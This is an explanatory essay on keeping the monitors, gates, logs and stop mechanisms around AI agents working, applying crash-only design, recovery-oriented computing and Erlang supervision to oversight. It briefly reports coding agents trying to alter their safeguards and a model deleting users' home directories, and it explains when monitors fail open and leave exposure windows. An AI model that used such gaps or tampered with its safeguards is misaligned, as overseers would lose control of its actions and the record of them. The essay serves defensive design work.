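# Recovery and prevention as ways to keep the monitoring and control of AI agents running

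## Why an agent can disrupt the software that watches it

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task on a computer. It reads files, runs commands, checks the results and chooses the next step, sometimes for hours without a person involved. Organisations that run agents usually also run control infrastructure, which is software that watches the agent, approves or blocks its actions, records them and can stop it. Like any software, control infrastructure can crash, hang or run out of memory. It often also runs on the same machine as the agent, where the agent's own commands can make it fail.

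Engineers deal with program failures in two ways. Prevention means arranging the system so that a given failure, or its harmful effect, cannot occur. Recovery means letting a component fail, then detecting the failure and restoring service. Three well-known approaches rely on recovery: crash-only software, which stops only by crashing and starts only by running its recovery code; the supervision trees of the programming language Erlang, in which some processes exist only to start, watch and restart others; and recovery-oriented computing, a research programme focused on fast repair. All three were developed for services that customers want back quickly. Control infrastructure has a different job, so the same approaches may not suit it.

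### The parts of an agent deployment

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a guide written for the Australian government, describes an agent as a loop that plans, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. The model does the planning, but on its own it only turns text into more text and cannot access files. The harness is the program that calls the model in a loop, turns its output into actions and feeds the results back in. Most of these actions are tool calls, which are structured requests to run a command or edit a file, for example. The commands run on a host, which is a physical or virtual machine, and often inside a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses they can reach. A common kind of sandbox is the container, which has its own view of files and processes but shares the host's operating-system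 kernel.

The control infrastructure adds four more parts:

- A gate is a check that an action must pass before it takes effect. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes one: since August 2026 the company's coding agent, on most of its subscription plans, has by default sent each tool call through a classifier that aims to block irreversible or destructive actions.
- A monitor inspects what the agent does. Some monitors feed a gate and some only raise an alarm. At OpenAI, according to the technology news site SecurityBrief, a model reads the internal coding agents' sessions within 30 minutes of their end and passes suspicious ones to human reviewers.
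- The log is the record of events, which people and monitors consult afterwards.
- The stop mechanism ends the agent's processes or withdraws its access.

In real products, the harness is not cleanly separated from the software that monitors and controls the agent. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) includes sandboxing, observability and the handling of retries and timeouts among the harness's components. In OpenAI's developer guide *Sandbox Agents*, the harness also handles approvals, tracing and recovery. If the harness crashes in a system built that way, the gate and the recording can stop too.

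### What the parts share

In the simplest deployment, the agent, its monitor and the log are all on a developer's own computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that coding agents work on the user's local files with the user's privileges. If the monitor and the log belong to the same user account, the operating system does not separate them from the agent.

An agent can disrupt its monitor through the resources they share. If the host runs out of memory, the operating system may kill a process to free some, and that process may be the monitor. A full disk stops logging. The process table, the operating system's list of running programs, has a maximum length, and once it is full nothing new can start, including a replacement for a dead monitor. A monitor that consults a remote model also depends on the network connection. Credentials, the keys and passwords that open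 other services, are another shared resource, because OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code written by an agent can use whatever files, credentials and network access are available in its environment.

Operating systems have had decades to develop protections against programs that interfere with each other. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 116 mechanisms from standard textbooks and looked for a counterpart to each in deployed agents. They found 11 in essentially the same form and no counterpart for 65, including all six mechanisms for accounting for and limiting resource use. An agent's transcript, which doubles as its audit log, sits in files that the agent's own tools can modify. Most of the verdicts (84 of the 116) are based on documentation and design rather than tests, so some are probably wrong or already out of date. The broad pattern is that agents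 gained an operating system's functions faster than its protections, and it would hold even if many of the verdicts were corrected.

In *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, Wei (2026) examined 70 publicly available agent projects, nearly all open source.

| What Wei looked at | Share of the 70 projects |
|---|---|
| Isolation: none, commands run directly on the host | 17% |
| Isolation: a separate process only | 45% |
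| Isolation: containers | 31% |
| Isolation: WebAssembly, a more finely restricted sandbox | 7% |
| Record of security events: none | 40% |
| Record of security events: basic text logs | 35% |
| Record of security events: structured records | 20% |
| Record of security events: tamper-evident records | 5% |

About six projects in ten run the agent's commands with no more than process separation from the rest of the machine. The survey counts each project once, however widely it is used, so it is a poor guide to how many working agents lack isolation. It does show what a developer who picks up one of these projects is likely to get.

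A container helps protect the control infrastructure only if that infrastructure runs outside it, and often it runs inside. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes harnesses running in the same container as the user's credentials and the files they work on, so that the run ends when the container fails. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the company's own hosted service began this way, with the session log, harness and sandbox in one container, and that the session was lost when the container failed. From outside, a bug in the harness looked the same as a dropped network packet or a container that had gone offline. Engineers could tell them apart only by opening a shell inside the container, which often held customers' data. Anthropic later moved the harness and the log out of the container. OpenAI's guide shows the harness both inside and outside the container and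 calls the shared layout convenient for prototypes.

### Three causes of disruption

Control infrastructure can fail without the agent causing it. Like any long-running software, it leaks memory, holds on to file locks and accumulates corrupted data. The logging itself can be the cause. Vaughan (2026) describes a bug in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose trace log kept writing heavily to the user's disk. The program constantly replaced old rows with new ones, so the log file's size stayed stable and didn't reveal the problem. OpenAI closed the bug report in June 2026.

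An agent can also disrupt monitoring by accident, in the course of its work. In July 2026 Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, in a statement posted by Willison (2026), explained a handful of cases in which the model GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. Most commonly, the model was trying to set up a temporary directory and mistakenly deleted the user's home directory, on machines where Codex ran with full access and no sandbox. Programs commonly keep their settings and records in the home directory, and Codex keeps its trace log there, so such a deletion can erase the record of what happened. More slowly, an agent can exhaust a machine's resources as it starts processes, allocates memory and fills storage during reasonable work. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), routine requests put an email server out of service. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, observes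 that the usual remedy, killing a process once it exceeds its limit, may come too late for an agent, which by then may have done something irreversible.

The remaining cause is deliberate interference. In its 2026 account of OpenAI's internal deployments, for example, SecurityBrief reported that coding agents can sometimes try to alter the safeguards around them.

For someone choosing between recovery and prevention, the causes differ mostly in when the monitor fails. A memory leak in the monitor can crash it at a time unrelated to what the agent is doing. An agent that disrupts the monitor by accident does so while it is working, probably on a demanding task. Deliberate interference is the worst case because the outage comes just before the action that the monitor would have caught, and it can happen again after every restart.

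Intent is not always easy to assign. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which supplies much of the field's standard vocabulary, separates malicious faults from faults that are deliberate but not malicious. Its example of the second kind is an operator who knowingly breaks a procedure without realising what damage may follow. An agent that removes a safeguard because the safeguard is stopping it from finishing a task would fit that description rather well.

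### Faults, errors and failures

Avižienis and colleagues distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A failure occurs when a system's service stops being correct. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, and it can lie dormant for years. Suppose a monitor contains a bug that only a very long command line triggers. The bug is the fault. When such a command arrives, it corrupts the monitor's memory, and this corrupted state is the error. The failure occurs when the monitor then stops giving verdicts.

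The chain continues upward because a component's failure is a fault in the larger system that contains it. The failed monitor is a fault in the oversight of the agent, but that oversight has not yet failed. It fails if a harmful action goes through unchecked, and a designer can still intervene between the monitor's failure and that action.

Faults also differ in whether they come back. A transient fault, such as a clash between two processes that happened to write at the same instant, usually vanishes on retry. A deterministic fault, like the one triggered by the long command line above, recurs whenever the same input recurs. Avižienis and colleagues use the words elusive and solid for nearly the same distinction, and they judge that most of the bugs left in large, complex software are elusive. This makes restarting a promising remedy, at least as long as nobody is choosing the inputs.

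Some failures are easier to detect than others. In a fail-stop failure, the component halts and others can detect that it has halted. In a Byzantine failure, it keeps running but behaves arbitrarily, possibly maliciously. (Avižienis and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for failures that look different to different users.) A monitor that halts can at least trigger an alarm and a restart. One that keeps approving everything because its state is corrupt looks healthy from outside, so a mechanism that responds only to crashes won't detect the failure.

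Two averages describe how often a component fails and how long it stays down: the mean time to failure (MTTF) and the mean time to repair (MTTR). Availability, the long-run share of time for which the component works, follows from them:

availability = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR)

A monitor that runs for 1,000 hours between failures and takes one hour to repair has an availability of 1,000 / 1,001, or about 99.9%. A monitor that fails every 10 hours and is back within 36 seconds has the same availability, because it depends only on the ratio of the two times. Recovery designs rely on this, since cutting the repair time to a hundredth improves availability as much as making failures a hundred times rarer, and is often far easier. Either monitor is down for just under nine hours a year, the first in about nine one-hour gaps and the second in roughly 875 gaps of 36 seconds.

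### Back soon, or in force at the right moment

The formula measures roughly what matters to a web shop, which needs its service back quickly. Most customers who see an error page for 36 seconds try again, so the shop loses only a small fraction of its sales.

Oversight has to be working when the agent attempts a harmful action. If a monitor runs for 99.9% of the year but the agent deletes the production database during the other 0.1%, the monitor has not prevented the loss, and restarting it does not bring the data back. A yearly average also doesn't show when the outages happen. If outages and harmful actions are unrelated, high availability makes it unlikely that they coincide. That assumption fails when the agent's own work causes the outage, and when the agent causes it on purpose, the availability figure is almost meaningless. The quantity to watch is the exposure window, the time from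 a monitor's failure until it works again, together with what the agent can do during that time.

The effect of disrupting a monitor depends on how the rest of the system treats a missing verdict. A system fails open if it allows actions while the check is unavailable, and fails closed if it refuses them. *Inside Claude Code's YOLO Classifier*, an unofficial account by the blogger finisky, describes a gate that fails closed. When the classifier times out or returns something unreadable, the gate blocks the action and leaves the decision to the user. According to the post, most software instead skips a broken check so that people can keep working.

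A system can keep its monitor running without keeping the monitor's check in force, and it can also keep the check in force while the monitor is down. A monitor can run normally while a configuration mistake stops some tool calls from reaching it, or while its verdicts arrive after the actions have taken effect. If the monitor is down for an hour behind a gate that fails closed, the gate blocks every action that needs approval, so no unchecked action gets through. With an unreliable classifier, however, such a gate constantly interrupts the user, and Avižienis and colleagues list availability and safety among the properties that designers have to trade against each other. The gate must also keep working when the monitor fails, which it will not do if the same full disk or mistaken deletion disables both. Foster advises enforcing the most important rules in a small trusted mechanism outside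 the part of the agent that generates its behaviour.

A monitor that only reviews sessions after they end, like the one at OpenAI, does not block the agent's actions even when it is running, so a few minutes of downtime does little more than delay its review. The restarted monitor can review everything it missed as long as the log survives, but a quick restart does not help if the log was on the disk that filled up or in the directory that the agent deleted.

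## How crash-only software and recovery-oriented computing work

Recovery-oriented computing grew out of the poor reliability of early commercial websites. Researchers at Berkeley and Stanford ran the project from 2001 to 2006. In *Embracing Failure*, Brown and Patterson (2001) cited a trade survey in which 65% of sites had suffered a customer-visible outage within six months, while every major vendor was advertising high availability. They blamed assumptions left over from the mainframe era: that hardware and software can have negligible failure rates, that designers can predict how a system will fail, and that the people who maintain it don't make mistakes.

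None of this was true of a web company. Its software changed weekly, and although each of its cheap machines rarely failed, it had so many that failures were frequent. Google's search cluster had about 8,000 machines, so memory faults that stopped 1% of them in a year stopped more than one a week. In *Recovery Oriented Computing* (2002), Patterson, Brown and colleagues found that operator error was the leading cause of outages at the internet sites they studied. Brown and Patterson also drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that small faults in complex, tightly coupled systems combine in ways nobody foresees. If he is right, even a careful list of possible failures will be incomplete.

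Recovery-oriented computing is based on the view that failure is a fact "not to be solved, but to be coped with over time", a phrase its proponents credit to the Israeli politician Shimon Peres. On this view, engineers should put more of their effort into repair.

### Why repair time is the easier target

Fox argues in *Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing* (2002) that working on MTTR is practical because people can measure it. Disk makers at the time quoted an MTTF of 120 years, and only the largest customers owned enough disks to check such a claim. Repairing a commercial database took hours, or days at worst, so anyone could test a vendor's figure for repair time.

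Short outages also do less damage to a business. In April 2002, a 280-minute outage at the auction site eBay made the news. Fox points out that with one six-minute outage a week, the site would have had about the same availability and probably made no headlines. For a monitor behind a gate that fails open, six minutes is still a long outage, because most commands finish in far less time.

Another of Fox's observations, that fast recovery in one layer of a system can mask failures from the layer above, is more useful for oversight. If a monitor restarts in two seconds and the gate waits up to ten seconds for a verdict, the gate receives a slow verdict rather than registering an outage.

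### Isolation, testing and benchmarks

Engineers can repair one part of a system without stopping the rest only if the parts are isolated from each other and another part can take over the work. Brown and Patterson therefore recommend clusters of separate machines that hold copies of the data. Operators can then take one machine out of service to repair it or to practise repairing it. Two copies of a monitor on the same host would not be isolated enough, because one full disk would stop both.

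The system also has to detect failures quickly. Brown and Patterson propose that components test each other by sending realistic requests and checking the answers. A component could test a monitor by regularly submitting an action that the monitor should block. This is a stronger test than a heartbeat, a regular signal that a component is running, because a monitor that approves everything can still send heartbeats.

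Recovery code seldom runs, so its bugs stay hidden until an emergency. Brown and Patterson want operators to trigger recovery code regularly in the live system, and to hold drills for repairs that need people. Fault injection, the deliberate creation of failures, makes this possible. Fox describes a tool that sits between a program and the standard library it uses to call the operating system. The tool makes some of those calls fail, and engineers watch how the program responds. A team could use the same method to test whether its gate still blocks actions when the disk is full.

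The project's researchers also wanted recovery benchmarks, hoping vendors would compete on them as they had on the common speed tests that helped make computers faster. Fox wanted the tests to measure whether a service is up, how much it slows during recovery, and how human operators affect the result. A benchmark for control infrastructure would also need to count the actions that took effect unchecked while the monitor was recovering.

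Brown and Patterson saw recovery as a complement to prevention. They expected good hardware and careful testing to reduce the number of failures, and recovery to handle those that still occurred.

### Undo for a whole system

The project's most ambitious technique was undo. Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built it for an e-mail server, where an administrator might, for example, misconfigure a spam filter and start losing mail. Their method has three steps:

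1. Rewind: the administrator returns the whole system, including the operating system, to a snapshot from before the mistake.
2. Repair: the administrator corrects the filter, or changes anything else that needs it.
3. Replay: the undo software feeds the repaired system all the mail and user requests that have arrived since the snapshot.

Restoring an ordinary backup would lose mail that arrived after the backup was made. Replay preserves that mail because a proxy in front of the server records each request before the server interprets it. The proxy records what the user wanted to do, such as delete a particular message, rather than which bytes changed on the disk. A faulty server therefore does not corrupt the record, which remains usable even if the administrator replaces the server software. Replay shares its code with normal operation, so everyday use exposes bugs in that code.

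Brown and Patterson tested the system with 10,000 simulated users at peak load. Recording added about half a second to the median mail-reading session, and they estimated that a 120-gigabyte disk would hold three weeks of records. Rewinding took almost ten minutes, mostly because of a workaround that kept the rewind itself reversible. The storage system's own restore, which could not be undone, took about eight seconds. Replay ran about 1.3 times as fast as the original traffic, so half an hour of peak mail took about 23 minutes to replay.

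Undo works best when people notice mistakes early. Stanford University's *Recovery-Oriented Computing (ROC)* (2003) cites studies in which most operator errors were noticed within seconds or minutes. When an agent works overnight, there may be no one watching to notice its mistakes. If it deletes the wrong directory, a snapshot still helps, provided the same command could not also delete the snapshot.

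Rewinding a system does not undo its effects on the outside world. For example, a user may already have read a message that the repaired filter removes during replay. Brown and Patterson's software detects such contradictions and tries to compensate for them, but it does not try to unsend mail already sent over the internet. Rewinding would also not reverse a payment made by an agent.

### Stopping by crashing, starting by recovering

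*Crash-Only Software* (Candea and Fox, 2003) defines a crash-only system by two equations, stop = crash and start = recover. Crashing the program is the only way to stop it, and every start runs its recovery code. Any program can crash or lose power, so it needs recovery code anyway. If that code works, an orderly shutdown procedure is one more thing to maintain, with bugs of its own, so Candea and Fox leave it out.

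They compared how long three systems took to reboot after an orderly shutdown and after a crash:

| System | Clean reboot | Crash reboot |
|---|---|---|
| RedHat 8 (Linux) | 104 seconds | 75 seconds |
| JBoss 3.0 application server | 47 seconds | 39 seconds |
| Windows XP | 61 seconds | 48 seconds |

A clean reboot takes longer because it includes the time to shut down. Candea and Fox call the comparison casual, and it is weak evidence about current software. Programs usually shut down cleanly because this design makes normal use faster. They keep recent changes in memory, where writing is fast, and need time to save them to disk before they stop. Crash-only software gives up some of that speed.

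The recovery code in a crash-only program should become more reliable because it runs at every start, so its bugs show up early. In most programs, recovery code gets little testing because programmers find crashes hard to simulate. This is a good argument, but Candea and Fox offer no measurements for it, and routine starts mostly test the easy cases. For example, starting a monitor that has no work waiting won't show how it handles a half-written record, though crashing it on purpose under load might.

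### The rules

Each component has a power-off switch that is entirely outside it and uses none of its code, so the switch works even if the component is stuck or corrupt. Examples are the Unix command `kill -9`, which makes the operating system end a process without the process's cooperation, and switching off a virtual machine. An agent's stop mechanism should be just as independent, since it has to work without any help from the agent.

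Crash-only software keeps all critical state in dedicated stores, such as databases, which must survive crashes and recover quickly. Candea (2005), in *Crash-Only Software and Microreboot*, defines critical state as state that the system could recreate only by having users repeat their actions. Losing any other state in a crash is acceptable. Candea and Fox's model of a good store is the original Postgres database, which added new records instead of overwriting old ones, so after a crash it only had to mark unfinished transactions as cancelled.

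Every call from one component to another has a timeout. If no answer arrives in time, the caller assumes that the other component has failed and reports the failure to a recovery manager, which can crash and restart that component. The component may only be slow, but crashing it makes the assumption true, and restarting it returns it to a known state.

Every resource comes with a lease, a permission that expires unless its holder renews it. For example, a watchdog might end a computation that fails to renew its lease on processor time. Even a free e-mail account could have a six-month lease that each login renews. Candea and Fox do not allow unlimited leases or timeouts, so a crashed component cannot hold a resource for ever.

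Each request carries all the information needed to process it, so a restarted component can take over where the old one stopped. The request also carries a time limit and a note on whether it is idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Viewing a shopping cart is idempotent, but placing an order normally isn't.

While a component restarts, its callers receive a retry-after message with an estimated recovery time. They resend the request if it is idempotent and its time limit allows. Otherwise the failure passes up the chain of callers until a component can handle it or the user sees an error. Retries can overload a component that has just recovered and crash it again, so Candea and Fox's design spaces them out and caps their number.

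When restarts do little harm, a recovery manager can act on suspicion. Fox's retrospective on the project, *Recovery-Oriented Computing (ROC)*, recommends turning even a slowdown or odd behaviour into a crash at once, and accepting some needless restarts. When the gate fails closed, a needless restart of the monitor only delays the agent, but when the gate fails open, each one creates a new exposure window.

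Operators can also restart a program before it fails, to clear out leaked memory and other accumulated damage. Candea gives the example of the Patriot missile defence system in the Gulf War, which had a software bug whose only workaround was to reboot every eight hours. Word of this reached the field too late, and one system failed to intercept a missile that hit a US Army barracks and killed 28 soldiers. In his other example, NASA's Mars Pathfinder detected that a process had missed its deadline, restarted itself and continued its mission. Pathfinder had time to restart after the fault appeared, whereas the Patriot system, like a monitor, had to be working at a particular moment.

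### A crash-only monitor

The rules are easier to follow in an example. Take a monitor that must approve an agent's riskier commands, behind a gate that fails closed. The gate and the monitor both run outside the agent's sandbox, and their data is divided up as follows:

| Data | Where it lives | After the monitor crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Log of requests, verdicts and results | Append-only store on another machine | Intact |
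| Policy, the rules the monitor applies | Store that the monitor can read but not change | Intact |
| Pending decisions | Durable queue, one numbered record per request | Intact, still without a verdict |
| Unfinished analysis | The monitor's memory | Lost |

This classification differs from Candea and Fox's in one respect, because they list access logs among the data that a service can sacrifice for performance. In control infrastructure, the log is critical state even by Candea's definition, because rerunning an agent will not reliably reproduce what it did the first time.

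Now suppose the agent asks to delete a batch of old customer records.

1. The gate adds the request to the queue as number 4172, with the exact command, the agent's session and a deadline two minutes away. The command does not run yet.
2. The monitor starts its review, runs out of memory after three seconds and dies.
3. After ten seconds without an answer, the gate alerts the recovery manager, which ends whatever is left of the old monitor and starts a new one.
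4. The new monitor loads the policy, finds that request 4172 has no verdict and reviews it from the beginning.
5. The gate carries out the verdict. If the deadline passes first, it refuses the command and the agent has to ask again.

The crash delays the agent but lets no request through unreviewed. Repeating the review is safe because a review changes nothing outside the monitor. The queue should still accept only one verdict per request, in case the old monitor was just slow and sends its verdict late. If the new monitor can't load its policy, it should not start, since a monitor with no rules might approve everything.

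Repeating a command safely is harder than repeating its review. If the gate crashes after running a command but before recording the result, the log shows an approval with no outcome, and the restarted gate cannot determine whether the command ran. Deleting the same records again does no harm, but a repeated payment costs money. Candea and Fox suggest using sequence numbers. The gate sends a number, such as 4172, with the payment, and the payment service ignores any request whose number it has already processed. If the outside service has no such check, the gate should verify whether the command ran or refer the decision to a person before trying again.

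Retries also need a limit, because some requests may crash every monitor that reads them. After, say, three crashes on the same request, the gate should refuse it and raise an alarm. Otherwise the monitor will keep restarting, and every other agent that depends on it will have to wait.

The design also leaves two gaps. The first is that a long-running command the monitor approved before the crash continues while the monitor is down, unless the command's permission is a lease that only a working monitor can renew. The second is that the recovery manager can fail. In *Improving Availability with Recursive Microreboots* (Candea, Cutler and Fox, 2004), the failure detector and the recovery manager watch and restart each other, while Erlang arranges its supervisors in a tree.

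### Limits that the designers acknowledge

Most requests in a crash-only system must be idempotent, meaning that running them twice has the same effect as running them once. Candea and colleagues describe the system's retries as having "execute at least once" semantics, so a request may run twice. Candea and Fox accept that this requirement rules out some applications. Crash-only design suits websites, where many requests only read data and designers can make many of the others safe to repeat. It also suits the review of an agent's actions, but the actions themselves are often unsafe to repeat, particularly those that send messages or money.

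The design does not handle Byzantine failures or data errors either. Timeouts don't catch a monitor that promptly gives wrong answers, and restarting it doesn't help if the policy in the store is wrong, because the new monitor loads the same policy. Candea and Fox leave these cases to other methods, such as running three copies of a component and taking a majority vote. Voting would help if one copy's memory became corrupt, but much less against bad judgement, since three copies of the same model are likely to make similar mistakes.

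Candea's dissertation adds limits that came out of building such systems:

- Restarts cure transient faults and seldom cure deterministic ones. They also don't replace bug fixing, and Candea warns that developers who rely on them to make up for weaker testing will let in more of the bugs that restarts can't cure.
- Restarting a long-running operation can throw away a lot of work. Regular checkpoints reduce the loss, but a checkpoint may preserve the corrupted state that the restart was supposed to remove.
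- Existing programs often mix important state with ordinary program logic. Candea considers this the most important obstacle to using the method on them.
- Some tightly coupled systems, such as real-time feedback controllers, may not suit the design at all.

Candea and Fox also limited their proposal to services that handle short requests inside one data centre and under one administration. An agent may work for hours and call services that belong to several companies. The operator can make its own gate, monitor and log crash-only, but it cannot control whether an outside service recognises a repeated request.

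### Disposable harnesses in current agent systems

The clearest current example is Anthropic's hosted agent service since its redesign. As Anthropic describes it, the session log is now kept in a store outside both the harness and the sandbox. The harness writes each event to the log while the agent works. If the harness crashes, the service starts a new one, which fetches the log and resumes from the last event, so nothing in the old harness needs to survive. Anthropic does not use the term crash-only, but the design is very close to Candea and Fox's rule about state stores.

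The sandbox is also disposable. When a container dies, the harness reports a failed tool call to the model, and if the model retries, the service can build a new container from a standard recipe. In Candea and Fox's design, a retry depends on whether the request is marked idempotent, but here the model decides. It may have more information about the task than a fixed mark could express, but it can also be wrong about whether the failed command had already taken effect. The same question arises if the harness crashes after a tool call has run but before the result reaches the log.

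The redesign also added some prevention by keeping credentials where the sandbox can't access them. For some tools, a separate proxy fetches the credential from a secure vault and makes the external call, so the harness never receives the credential either. A replacement harness can therefore start work without anyone giving it credentials.

The new design is also faster, because the model can start without waiting for a container. Anthropic reports that the median wait for the first output fell by roughly 60%. It does not report how often harnesses crash or how often sessions resume correctly, so its account is evidence that the design is practical but does not measure how well recovery works.

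The log may be the most valuable part for oversight. Anthropic says it holds every model call, tool call and result, so a whole run can be reconstructed from it. The harness can read the log in sections and continue from where it last stopped. A monitor with the same access could resume after a crash from the last event it examined.

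## How Erlang supervision trees work

Erlang's designers arranged the processes that restart others, called supervisors, in a hierarchy so that the system can recover when one of them crashes. A supervisor watches ordinary processes, another supervisor watches that one, and so on up to a single supervisor at the top. Ericsson developed Erlang from the mid-1980s for telephone exchanges, which run for years without stopping, handle tens of thousands of activities at once and take new software while calls are in progress. In his doctoral thesis, *Making reliable distributed systems in the presence of software errors*, Armstrong (2003), one of the language's designers, assumes that programs this large always ship with errors. He aims to stop an error in one part from damaging the rest.

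### Processes that share nothing

An Erlang program consists of many small processes. The language provides them, and creating one takes far fewer resources than creating an operating-system process, so a program can have one for every user or call. Each process has its own data and shares it only by sending copies in messages, so a process that corrupts its own data leaves the others' intact. A supervisor can then discard the faulty process and start a new one.

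Messages can get lost, and a sender knows that one has arrived only if the receiver replies. A gate that relies on such messages therefore can't treat the lack of a reply from the monitor as approval.

Armstrong advises programmers to "let it crash", meaning that they should write code only for the cases the specification covers and let the process crash in all others. His example is a program that turns the instructions `load` and `store` into numeric codes. The specification doesn't mention `jump`, so the program should crash when it receives that instruction and leave another process to handle the error. Many programmers would instead guess what the specification should have said, which Armstrong considers a mistake.

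Crashing rather than guessing is good advice for monitors. Suppose an agent gets a new tool that the monitor's policy doesn't cover. If the monitor guesses and approves the tool's use, that approval looks exactly like a considered one, whereas other processes can detect a crash. But crashing is only safe here if a gate blocks the agent's actions while the monitor is down.

### How one process learns that another has crashed

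OTP is the standard framework of libraries that comes with Erlang. Its current manual, *Processes*, describes two ways for a process to detect that another has ended.

A link connects two processes so that when either ends, the runtime sends the other an exit signal with the reason. If the reason is `normal`, nothing happens. Any other reason ends the receiving process too, so linked processes fail as a group. A process can avoid this by trapping exits, as supervisors do, which turns the signal into an ordinary message it can act on. No process can trap a `kill` signal sent on purpose. This signal does the job of the external power-off switch in crash-only software, except that the runtime can't force native code, such as a library written in C, to stop running.

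The other mechanism, which Erlang calls a monitor, works in only one direction. One process watches another and receives a message when that process ends, but is otherwise unaffected. An Erlang monitor doesn't inspect an agent's actions, but a gate could use one to watch the process that does. The gate could then refuse pending requests as soon as the message arrives, without waiting for a timeout.

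These reports are sometimes wrong. If two linked processes run on different machines and the network connection breaks, each gets an exit signal with the reason `noconnection`, although the other may still be running. A supervisor that reacts by starting a new monitor may then have two running, which is another reason for the gate to accept only one verdict per request.

### The supervisor's settings

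A supervisor does none of the application's work. Its code is generic and comes with OTP, and the programmer supplies a list of children and a few settings. It starts the children in the order of the list and stops them in reverse. Erlang/OTP's *Supervisor Behaviour* gives these options:

| Setting | Option | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Restart type, for each child | `permanent` (default) | The supervisor always restarts the child |
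| | `transient` | It restarts the child only after an abnormal end |
| | `temporary` | It never restarts the child |
| Strategy, for the group | `one_for_one` (default) | It restarts only the child that ended |
| | `rest_for_one` | It also stops and restarts the children that come later in the list |
| | `one_for_all` | It stops and restarts all the children |
| Shutdown, for each child | `brutal_kill` | It kills the child at once |
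| | A time limit (default for workers: 5 seconds) | It asks the child to stop, then kills it when the time is up |
| | `infinity` (default for supervisors) | It waits for as long as the child takes |

Armstrong's thesis has only two strategies, which he calls "or" and "and" supervision. "Or" supervision corresponds to `one_for_one` and suits children that work independently. "And" supervision corresponds to `one_for_all` and suits children that can't work without each other.

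The last setting is restart intensity, which limits how often a supervisor may restart its children. If more than R restarts occur within T seconds, the supervisor stops all its children and then itself. The supervisor above it then either restarts it, with everything under it, or also stops. The limit is meant for deterministic faults, which can recur after a restart. Each step up the tree restarts more of the system and clears more state, which may remove a fault that a smaller restart did not.

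By default, a supervisor allows one restart in five seconds, and other values need some care. A supervisor that allows ten restarts in one second will keep restarting processes indefinitely even if they crash ten times a second. The limits multiply across levels. If each of two levels allows ten restarts, a child that keeps crashing restarts 100 times before the top supervisor shuts down. The OTP guide calls this probably excessive and suggests a limit of three for the top level.

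### A tree for an agent and its oversight

Consider a supervisor with four children that start in this order:

1. The logger, a `permanent` child with five seconds to write out its last records when it has to stop.
2. The monitor, also `permanent`. As a `transient` child it would stay down if a bug made it end normally.
3. The gate, `permanent` as well. It sends each request to the monitor and records the result with the logger.
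4. The agent session, which runs the harness. It is `transient`, so it restarts after a crash but not once the task is finished.

The last three use the `brutal_kill` shutdown setting. A top supervisor watches the supervisor of these four. The agent's commands run in a sandbox outside the Erlang program.

Suppose the monitor runs out of its allotted memory while reviewing a command, and a new monitor takes two seconds to load its policy.

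With `one_for_one`, the supervisor restarts only the monitor. The agent session carries on and may submit more actions in those two seconds, so the gate has to hold or refuse them to prevent them from running unmonitored. The gate should also address the monitor by a registered name, which the new monitor takes over. The new monitor has a different process identifier, so a gate that kept the old one would go on sending requests to a process that no longer exists.

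If the monitor crashes under `rest_for_one`, the supervisor ends the session, then the gate, and then restarts the monitor, the gate and the session in that order. The logger keeps running, and the new session has to resume the interrupted task from the log. No agent session runs without a monitor, except in the instant before the kill takes effect. This depends on the shutdown setting. With the default time limit, the old session could continue for up to five seconds after the monitor crashed, and the supervisor would not start the new monitor until the session and the gate had both stopped.

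With `one_for_all`, the supervisor restarts the logger too. This doesn't help, because the logger doesn't depend on the monitor, and it leaves a gap in the record during the outage. The strategy would make sense if the logger and the monitor kept matching state, such as a shared count of events.

`rest_for_one` fits this tree best because each child depends on those before it. The tree should still have a gate that fails closed, because a restart strategy only takes effect after the supervisor detects the crash.

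### When the monitor keeps crashing

Suppose instead that one command crashes every monitor that reads it, and the supervisor has the default limit of one restart in five seconds.

Under `one_for_one`, the new monitor is ready after two seconds. The gate submits the same command again, and the monitor crashes a second later. Another restart would be the second within five seconds, so the supervisor stops the session, the gate and the logger, and then itself. The top supervisor restarts the whole group, and if the command is still in the gate's queue, the cycle repeats until the top supervisor shuts down too.

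Under `rest_for_one` or `one_for_all`, the outcome may be different because the session also has to restart. If it needs 20 seconds to reload its log and reach the same command, the crashes come about 22 seconds apart and never exceed the restart limit. The monitor could then crash about 3,900 times a day without the supervisor shutting down.

A longer period helps. If three restarts are allowed in ten minutes, the fourth crash would exceed the limit after little more than a minute. The OTP guide warns that a long period counts unrelated crashes together, which is a real problem for a telephone exchange. It seems acceptable for oversight, because a person should look at a monitor that has crashed four times in ten minutes, whatever the causes. The crash-only monitor's limit of three crashes per request would also work, but it would have to count crashes per command, because the restarted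 session submits the command as a new request.

A program that runs many agents can add children to a supervisor at runtime, for example a session and a monitor for each new task. If the supervisor crashes and restarts, it brings back only the children in its original list, so the added ones are lost. If one supervisor held all the sessions and another held all the monitors, a restart of the second would leave the sessions running without monitors. Keeping each session in the same small subtree as its monitor avoids this, because the two then disappear together.

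The supervisor can be a bottleneck because it handles one event at a time and does nothing else while it restarts a child, as *Supervision Without Blocking* (Uwejan and Dogdu, 2026) points out. If the monitor spends two seconds loading its policy during startup, a gate that crashes in that time can't be restarted until the monitor has finished. A monitor that takes a minute to load a large model would block restarts for the whole group for that minute.

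### After the top supervisor gives up

When the top supervisor exits, the application ends. If the operator has marked the application as `permanent`, the Erlang runtime shuts down as well. The monitor, the gate, the logger and the session have then all stopped, but a script that the agent started earlier may still be running in the sandbox.

What that script can do depends on how the sandbox connects to outside systems. If the gate holds all the credentials and provides the only network route, the script can damage only the sandbox's own files. If the sandbox has its own credentials and an open connection, the script can keep changing outside systems with no check and no record. The supervisors' settings are the same in both cases, so they don't determine whether the arrangement fails open or closed. The designer has to settle that outside the tree, for example with a lease that stops the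 sandbox unless a working gate renews it.

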